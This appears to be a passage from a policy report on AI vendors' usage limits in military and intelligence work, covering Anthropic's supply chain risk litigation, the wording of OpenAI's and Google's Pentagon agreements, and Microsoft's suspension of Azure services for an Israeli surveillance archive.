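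Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic proposed the limits because it knew how its models behave and fail, not because it wanted to second-guess military operations.

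### Two courts, two rulings

A supply chain risk designation lets the military exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, which it did on 9 March. The California case concerned a power Congress created in 2010, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Washington case, in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

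In March Lin suspended the government's measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation broke the 2010 law and was arbitrary. The government had based its risk assessment largely on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, but later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was a lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe, given that agencies were discussing the company's new Mythos model with it and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use the model.

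The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the free speech claim because it attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports.

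The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Anthropic argued that the law targeted hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading treats open licence terms like sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

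The majority's reading creates a problem for anyone who wants usage policies to have more force. If a vendor becomes a supply chain risk because it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable, better monitoring or a working cut-off would strengthen the case for excluding it. Anthropic lost even though it had neither on Claude Gov.

Both cases may continue. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but the parties agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the final ruling too, and ABC News reported that the ruling was still in effect on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its other case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of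 War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin has ruled against the wider bans covering other agencies and contractors' private business.

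Neither judgment settles which uses of a model in targeting are acceptable. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, and the D.C. Circuit decided only that the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic.

### What the red lines leave out

Claude's reported work in Maven did not cross either red line. A person approved the strikes, at least officially, so this was not lethal autonomous warfare, and the people under observation were not Americans. In the hypothetical pipeline, the army could use Claude for the code, the summaries, the database, the ranked list and the final order, provided an officer approved each target between the ranked list and the order.

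Shoker and Dorsey criticise this gap. They argue that the speed and volume of targeting can make human control nominal, and cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. A company may gain a reputation for responsibility by promising not to support fully autonomous weapons while its model contributes to strikes that nobody has time to check.

Anthropic's reason for its weapons limit also applies, in part, to decision support. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target alone, its rankings are safe only insofar as a person can catch its mistakes. A red line that requires a human decision does not ensure that the person can catch them. A stricter contract could require the military to record what an officer checked before each strike, or set a minimum review time.

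There is a fair defence of Anthropic's narrower line. The company knows how Claude behaves in its own tests, but not how an officer uses the ranked list, and on Claude Gov it cannot find out. Shoker and Dorsey themselves say that testing should cover the whole arrangement of model, data, screens, staff and operational tempo, which no vendor controls. A ban on removing the human altogether is also easier to state, and perhaps to verify, than a rule about adequate attention. This explains why a vendor might start with such a ban, but it is a less convincing reason to go no further once the vendor has learned that its model is ranking hundreds of targets a day.

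Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons forbids some uses of Claude that "any lawful use" would permit. The Brennan Center notes that the Pentagon's directive does not ban weapons that identify and fire on targets without human involvement. The directive requires senior officials to review whether such weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but broader human decisions about where and how to deploy a weapon may satisfy that standard. The Internet Governance Project objects that no fully autonomous weapons exist yet, though it also describes systems in Ukraine that detect and strike targets, sometimes without meaningful human oversight.

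The surveillance limit covers more component work than the weapons limit does. US agencies can legally buy location records, browsing histories and financial data in bulk, and until recently nobody could analyse so much material. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from doing that analysis. A model that merges and summarises purchased records would therefore breach the surveillance limit even if an official reviewed every result, whereas a model that ranks bombing targets does not breach the weapons limit as long as an official approves the targets. But the surveillance limit depends on nationality, so it would not protect an Iranian or Venezuelan whose records Claude analysed.

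### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Combat is unpredictable, and lives may be lost if an officer discovers mid-operation that a supplier's rules forbid the next step. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same case for the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful uses. At oral argument, two D.C. Circuit judges were uneasy about depending on such a supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

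The Pentagon had little evidence of an actual veto. Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. An army should not have to call a supplier during a battle, but this objection is weaker against a fixed term that both sides know before they sign, because commanders can plan around it.

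Shoker and Dorsey also criticize the company's position, but from the opposite direction. Under the law of armed conflict, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They therefore hold states responsible for showing, in a way that others can verify, that their AI systems comply with the law, and companies for supplying the information needed to judge. A vendor's red line cannot replace the states' duty because it covers only one company's product.

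The same argument undermines "any lawful use", because the term is only as protective as the state's own legal checks, and Hegseth has cut several of them. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, and he ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the Iran war. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon also halved the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing. Elected governments are in principle better placed than companies to set limits on war, but the people who would apply those limits inside the Pentagon are losing their jobs, and Congress has done little to regulate military AI.

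Anthropic could defend its refusal without claiming authority over the military. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Internet Governance Project says a private company has the right to walk away, and even Thayer agrees that a company may decline government work. The remaining dispute is over what the government may do after a company refuses. In its petition to the full D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

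Being free to refuse gives a supplier little influence when the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and Grok was already producing targets in Maven during the first days of the Iran war.

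## The OpenAI and Google agreements for classified networks

OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) contains excerpts published the next day and two more clauses added on 2 March. The full contract is still secret. OpenAI announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The published clauses are weaker, because they begin by letting the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies.

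### What "independently direct" forbids

Under the 28 February text, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this ban applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The words "independently direct" cover a model that steers an armed drone or picks its target with no person deciding in between. Like Anthropic's red line on autonomous warfare, they hardly apply to a model that advises someone, so the army's version of the invented pipeline would comply as long as an officer approves the target. The word "autonomous" narrows the ban further. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of such weapons as ones that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If a person must choose a missile's target, the missile is outside that definition, so the clause does not apply to a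 model that recommends the target.

The rest of OpenAI's ban applies only to weapons over which some other rule strictly requires human control. The main candidate for such a rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to approve each attack. Some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from the directive's review by senior officials. The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons, a category that arguably includes targeting software on a headquarters server. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the directive never defines "appropriate" and that the US government calls the term flexible.

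OpenAI's contract also bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules. A model that approved a strike in an officer's place would break this term, but a model that wrote a ranked list for the officer to approve after a few seconds probably would not.

The sentence on testing covers more component work. It requires rigorous testing of "any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", so it could apply to a model that only formats an order for a missile's control software. However, testing shows whether a component works as intended and does not limit what the military uses it for.

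### Whether later rule changes loosen the contract

OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by rewriting its own rules. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive's version of 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the dated reference suggestive but not conclusive. The expert consulted by Astral Codex Ten doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

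On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a rapid update of Directive 3000.09, which was due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of an update that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces human judgment. If OpenAI is wrong about the dates, a looser directive would automatically loosen the company's contract.

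Even if the directive stays the same, its effect depends on how the military classifies a weapon. Just Security observed in July that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could change such a weapon's status without changing its software.

### What "intentionally" leaves out

The first version of OpenAI's contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as defined by existing surveillance law. It also barred use of the model for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws allow it. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on 2 March to add that the model shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second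 added sentence says that the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.

The addition better protects anyone the military singles out. An analyst who bought an American's location records and asked the model to reconstruct that person's movements would be acting deliberately, and having bought the records would not excuse the tracking.

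But the qualifiers leave out information about Americans that is collected incidentally. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were American, the military obtained the locations of nearly a million Americans, arguably without meaning to track any of them. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) adds that compliance may then depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what it reveals.

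The word "surveillance" is a problem too. Laperruque explains that the government has long argued that it covers collecting data but not searching data the government already holds. A general model mostly searches data that has already been collected. In the interior ministry's version of the invented pipeline, for instance, the model collects nothing. The new sentence mentions the "use" of commercial data, which suggests it covers some analysis, but OpenAI has published no definitions that would settle this. Anthropic's public policy of November 2026 is clearer because it names the analysis of previously collected data.

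OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this meaningful but asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Pentagon run a task for it. None of the surveillance clauses protects foreigners abroad.

### Cloud-only deployment and weapons in the field

OpenAI adds three safeguards to these clauses: the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety stack (the model's refusal training, classifiers and monitoring), and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the deployment. OpenAI claims that its cloud arrangement cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need "edge deployment", which means running the model on a device in the field, such as a computer inside a drone.

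Jamming and limited bandwidth can cut a drone off from its operators, so drones in a swarm need a lot of processing power on board (DroneDJ, 2026). A model on a distant server could not fly a drone through jamming. However, Astral Codex Ten objects that an AI in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely where the connection holds, just as a human pilot can.

A weapon may also not need a connection to the model during the attack. Suppose an engineer uses a cloud model to write a drone's navigation and target-recognition code. The model then ranks the forty vehicles, and an officer loads the top ten into the drone's memory. After takeoff the drone loses its link, and a small onboard vision system chooses which of the ten to hit. The drone fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's model wrote the software and supplied the target list, but it is not on board and has not directed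 the attack "independently".

Cloud-only deployment therefore prevents OpenAI's own model from running on an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't stop the model from helping to build or prepare one. Such weapons are not hypothetical. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software.

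The cloud also lets OpenAI run classifiers on requests, and these would spot target-recognition code more easily than the engineer's ordinary-looking loading code.

### Spoken commands for a drone swarm

Two weeks before OpenAI signed, reports described a much narrower military role for its technology. The Pentagon was running a $100 million contest for software that would let commanders control drone swarms by voice. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies selected to compete. Its technology would only turn commanders' spoken words into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but DroneDJ reports that an OpenAI spokesperson promised to ensure the use followed the company's policies. Applied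 Intuition, the integrator in this arrangement, led one of the bids.

This resembles the last step of the invented pipeline, in which the model reformats an officer's approval. OpenAI's role was distant in that another company built the system and a commander decided what the drones should do. But few technical steps separated the model from the drones, which would act on its output, so a misheard word could send them the wrong way.

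The model's role stays narrow when commands are simple. If the command is "left", the model has almost nothing to decide. But if a commander tells the swarm to search a riverbank and follow anyone who leaves, something has to work out which drones should go and who counts as leaving. If the general model does that, it has begun to plan the operation, even though its official job is still translation. A contract could prevent this by listing the permitted commands, or by requiring the commander to confirm each instruction before the software sends it.

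Defence officials also wanted a narrow role for generative AI. They told Bloomberg that it should translate commands but not control how the drones behave, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's public policy of November 2026 bans components for operating weapons, so it would forbid even translating commands for an armed swarm, while OpenAI's published contract language would allow that translation.

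### The safety stack and the released papers

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can use it to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. In principle, the safety stack is the strongest of the three safeguards, because a classifier can block a request before any harm occurs, whereas a contract dispute starts only after a breach. Tillipman finds it ironic that OpenAI may have more practical control over military use than Anthropic sought in its contract.

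The published clauses do not settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. In his January strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and that he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Neither of Altman's remarks suggests that OpenAI expects to win such a dispute by citing its contract.

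In September 2026, a freedom of information lawsuit produced a document labelled version P00003 of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, both sides had signed a separate paper on 6 February indicating OpenAI's agreement to that version.

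OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson described the document as an earlier draft, and said that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that the document was not the final version. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the section's text.

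The papers show that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. It could also describe a model trained to refuse less but still used behind classifiers. Targeting work would require some loosening, since the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise drone strikes when The Intercept asked. Because the final text isn't public, outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI loosened its model or what its classifiers block.

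The same amendment describes the work of cleared staff, the third safeguard, which OpenAI presents as extra assurance that its red lines will hold. According to The Intercept, the amendment has OpenAI engineers help the government install and use the system, and lets them work in "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands. An engineer who sits with the users can learn things about a pipeline that no classifier can detect. But that engineer's job is to make the system work, and the published text gives staff no power to stop a use. A section headed "System Oversight" might give them that power, but the government redacted all of it.

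More than 400 pages in the release cover the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the later amendments. The deals paid for prototypes meant to improve "military advantage", military usefulness or decision-making. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, which could give them test datasets and briefings on its missions and threats. The companies would advise on its AI strategy, explain how their models perform, forecast risks and join simulated exercises. The shared terms also describe refining the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

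These terms weaken the argument that a vendor of a general model cannot know what its customers do with it. A company that receives mission briefings and helps refine its model for intelligence analysis knows far more than one that sells access through a reseller, though it may still know nothing about a particular strike. Amodei said he did not know when asked whether Claude had played a part in the attack on the school in Minab. The documents also don't show that any of the models ended up in a weapon, since "autonomous systems" can include unarmed ones.

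### Google's limits without a veto

Google signed a classified agreement on 27 April 2026 as an amendment to its existing Pentagon contract. It gives the military access to Google's models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), and a source told Axios that it permits "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported the detailed wording, which Reuters could not verify.

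According to that report, which The Jerusalem Post carried, both parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The wording on weapons expressly includes "target selection". Under the agreement, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

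Google's text comes closer to covering the ranked list than OpenAI's because it mentions target selection. But Google's "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clause, and an officer's quick approval might count as appropriate oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds of human review for AI weapons, Axios reports. That rule would still permit the 20-second checks that some Israeli soldiers reportedly made.

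The duty to adjust the filters matters more than the choice of verb. OpenAI says it controls its safety stack, while Google has reportedly agreed to change its own on request. Google may also be unable to see the military's queries or what happens to the answers, because the classified networks are cut off from the public internet, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. More than 580 Google employees had urged the company to refuse all classified work for this reason.

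Google had a commercial reason to sign. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, and that refusing could have brought legal and business risks, as it just had for Anthropic. A Google spokesperson said the company supports work such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The agreement doesn't limit the military to these tasks.

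Google had also entered the drone-swarm contest, but withdrew on 11 February. It officially cited a lack of resources, although records seen by Bloomberg pointed to an internal ethics review. The Next Web infers that Google will sell access to a general model but will not build a product for a specific weapon. That distinction keeps Google's engineers out of weapons work, but an integrator with API access could still have Gemini translate the same spoken commands.

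### How the type of contract affects a vendor's rights

Tillipman points out that contractors often restrict how the government may use their products. Their power to do so depends largely on how the government buys those products. Most purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts.

| Way of buying | Where the terms on use come from |
|---|---|
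| Commercial purchase under FAR Part 12 | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point |
| AI added to an existing software licence | The terms of the older licence usually apply |
| Order from a central government price schedule | The master agreement applies, and the ordering agency can change little |
| Negotiated contract under FAR Part 15 | The agency and vendor negotiate specific terms, which takes longer |
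| "Other transaction" for research or prototypes | The two sides can agree almost anything, outside the FAR |

The July 2025 deals were other transactions rather than ordinary federal contracts. OpenAI did not say in February what kind of contract it had signed, but the released papers show that its classified agreement amended the July deal, so that agreement is probably an other transaction too. This left OpenAI free to negotiate strong limits, but without standard protections to fall back on where it failed to secure them. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. An other transaction has only the dispute procedure that the parties wrote into it, and OpenAI has not published one.

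Repeating existing law in a contract can still help a vendor. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional rights, but it could claim that the same conduct broke its agreement. But Tillipman notes that the government interprets the law first and acts on its interpretation, while a dispute may take months or years. If the model reaches the military inside an integrator's product, a separate contract between the vendor and the integrator may govern its use.

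OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract. This would end lawful uses along with the forbidden one, and only after the forbidden use had happened. It might not work, since Tillipman cites a report that the government would use its powers to keep Claude running until it had a replacement. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also requires contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Under such a term, OpenAI might need the government's permission to cut off service, or even to update a classifier that blocks military requests.

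## Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance archive

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft switched off some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because of how the unit was using them. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, calls this perhaps the first time since the Gaza war began that a major US technology company revoked the Israeli army's access to any of its products. The case concerns storage more than general models, but many customers reach general models through the same clouds, and the cloud owners have similar trouble finding out what those customers are doing.

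Microsoft was responding to a press investigation. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

### How the archive grew

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. It reports that Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. By early 2022, according to the article, engineers from both sides were building it and in daily contact. Microsoft disputes much of this, saying that Nadella attended for ten minutes, that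 the meeting was about protection from cyberattacks, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services.

Before the move, the unit's own servers held the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Azure let it store the calls of millions, and several sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of that data may belong to other units, since dozens of them buy Azure services.

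Storage turned the surveillance of suspects into the surveillance of a population, though it seems even further from a strike or an arrest than the engineer's loading code in the invented pipeline. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer described searching it for an excuse to arrest someone when there was no good reason to. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. It is unclear whether the unit needed Microsoft. One source said buying servers would have been much cheaper, while others said the military's servers alone could not hold so much data.

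### Why an earlier review found no breach

Microsoft had already investigated after employees and the public raised concerns about its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, it announced that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken the terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). The company added that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli government does on other companies' clouds.

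Neither of those gaps explains the result, because the archive was on Microsoft's own servers. IHRB attributes the result partly to the interviews, in which the best-informed people disclosed the least. According to one of +972 Magazine's intelligence sources, executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the unit was storing, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The unit had told them that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio. This is one anonymous person's account, though later events at the subsidiary are consistent with it.

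The reviewers may also have looked for the wrong kind of breach. In May, Microsoft described its rules as forbidding any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in ways the law prohibits. To find a violation of that rule, an investigator has to connect a stored recording to someone's injury, possibly through several steps taken by other people on other systems. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft relied on a different prohibition. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, describes the terms as prohibiting uses that "facilitate the mass surveillance of civilian populations". Storing the calls is enough to break this rule, whatever happens to the people recorded. Microsoft says it has refused to support mass surveillance for more than two decades, so it may have applied a different part of its existing rules rather than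 changed them.

### What Microsoft could examine

On 15 August 2025 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers therefore used only Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These records supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

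Billing records show how many terabytes a customer stores, in which country, and which services it uses, but not whether the data consists of recorded phone calls, satellite images or backups. Emails between engineers can narrow the possibilities, but much of the explanation of what the data was came from the journalists' sources. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". Microsoft therefore acted on circumstantial evidence, without hearing any recordings. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. Microsoft has described the evidence cautiously in public, but it told Israeli officials outright that Unit 8200 had violated the terms, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

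Smith's explanation is incomplete, because some of the Guardian's evidence came from Microsoft's own files. The newspaper reported that Unit 8200 had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. The documents apparently did not include the project's ultimate goal. But a signals intelligence unit intercepts communications, so Microsoft had reason to ask whose communications these were, years before any journalist did. In a shareholder proposal to Microsoft, IPJC (2026) similarly complains that the Guardian, rather than the company's own human rights checks, identified the misuse.

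Cloud companies have good reasons not to open customers' files. Hospitals, law firms and newspapers depend on the same promise of privacy as armies do, and few of them would stay with a supplier that searched their data whenever someone made an accusation. A company can still investigate without opening files, by asking a customer to describe its data in writing before building a special system for it, or by questioning its own engineers. Some cloud companies also run automated checks on prompts to general models, as AWS does on Bedrock, so a customer's requests to a model may be easier to check than its stored files.

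### What stayed on and where the data went

The unit had been using the archive for about three years when Microsoft acted. Engadget's *Israel is reportedly storing millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers* dates the surveillance effort to 2022. The shutdown came seven weeks after the first article, and the unit seems to have used that time to move data. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's finding that the unit hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre after publication. Sources said the data might be going to AWS, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about it.

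Microsoft acknowledges, citing public reporting, that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competing cloud. If so, the unit lost a supplier but kept the recordings. Microsoft could have frozen the account in August, but that would have penalised a customer for allegations the company had not yet checked, and it would not have undone three years of use.

The military's public account is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. After the August article appeared, a military spokesperson told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping the army store or process data and had not done so before. But Microsoft had said in May that it supplied the defence ministry with Azure cloud services, and in September it found that the ministry had been using storage in the Netherlands.

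The shutdown covered only some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith told employees that cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and according to the final report, Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services. The AI services include language translation, a typical component task that could help an analyst read intercepted calls or an official answer letters. EFF, a digital rights group, objected in May 2026 that Microsoft had not explained exactly which services it had suspended. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how the disabled AI services differed from those that remain, or whether any of them involved a general model.

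In a letter published with Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), rights groups asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

### What followed in 2026

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (11 May 2026) reports that the investigation reached Microsoft's Israeli office in the spring, when a team from headquarters came to examine the sales department that deals with the defence ministry. The team questioned Alon Haimovich, the subsidiary's general manager, about a claim that local management had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. It also looked at units other than 8200 and found further uses that Microsoft considers violations. Haimovich and several managers in the governance department then left, and Microsoft France temporarily took charge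 of the office.

Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) presents the departure as an ordinary career move and praises the subsidiary's growth. Globes relies largely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to respond to its report.

The company's final report, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) covered on 5 June, left the September findings unchanged. As The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out, nobody had examined the contents of the military's data, and the report omits the departures in Israel. It doesn't mention the other units either. Microsoft announced work in five areas:

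- a stronger review before it signs contracts related to national security;
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic checks of how its policies apply when a project or a conflict changes;
- clearer guidance for employees on acceptable use;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

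None of these lets Microsoft see more of a customer's data. They are mostly meant to pass what employees already know to people who can act on it, which makes sense if the first review failed because local staff kept quiet. Microsoft does not explain what went wrong to prompt the item on clearances, but employees with Israeli clearances may have been unable to tell headquarters what they knew, or may have believed they were. OpenAI counts cleared staff among its safeguards at the Pentagon, and the Israeli case suggests that such staff need a lawful way to report what they learn.

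European regulators could examine what Microsoft would not. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has asked Ireland's data protection regulator to act over the archive and alleges that Microsoft obscured evidence of illegal processing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. Microsoft already had a reason to act that had little to do with its usage policy. According to IHRB, the company was alarmed that storing the data in Europe exposed it to EU law.

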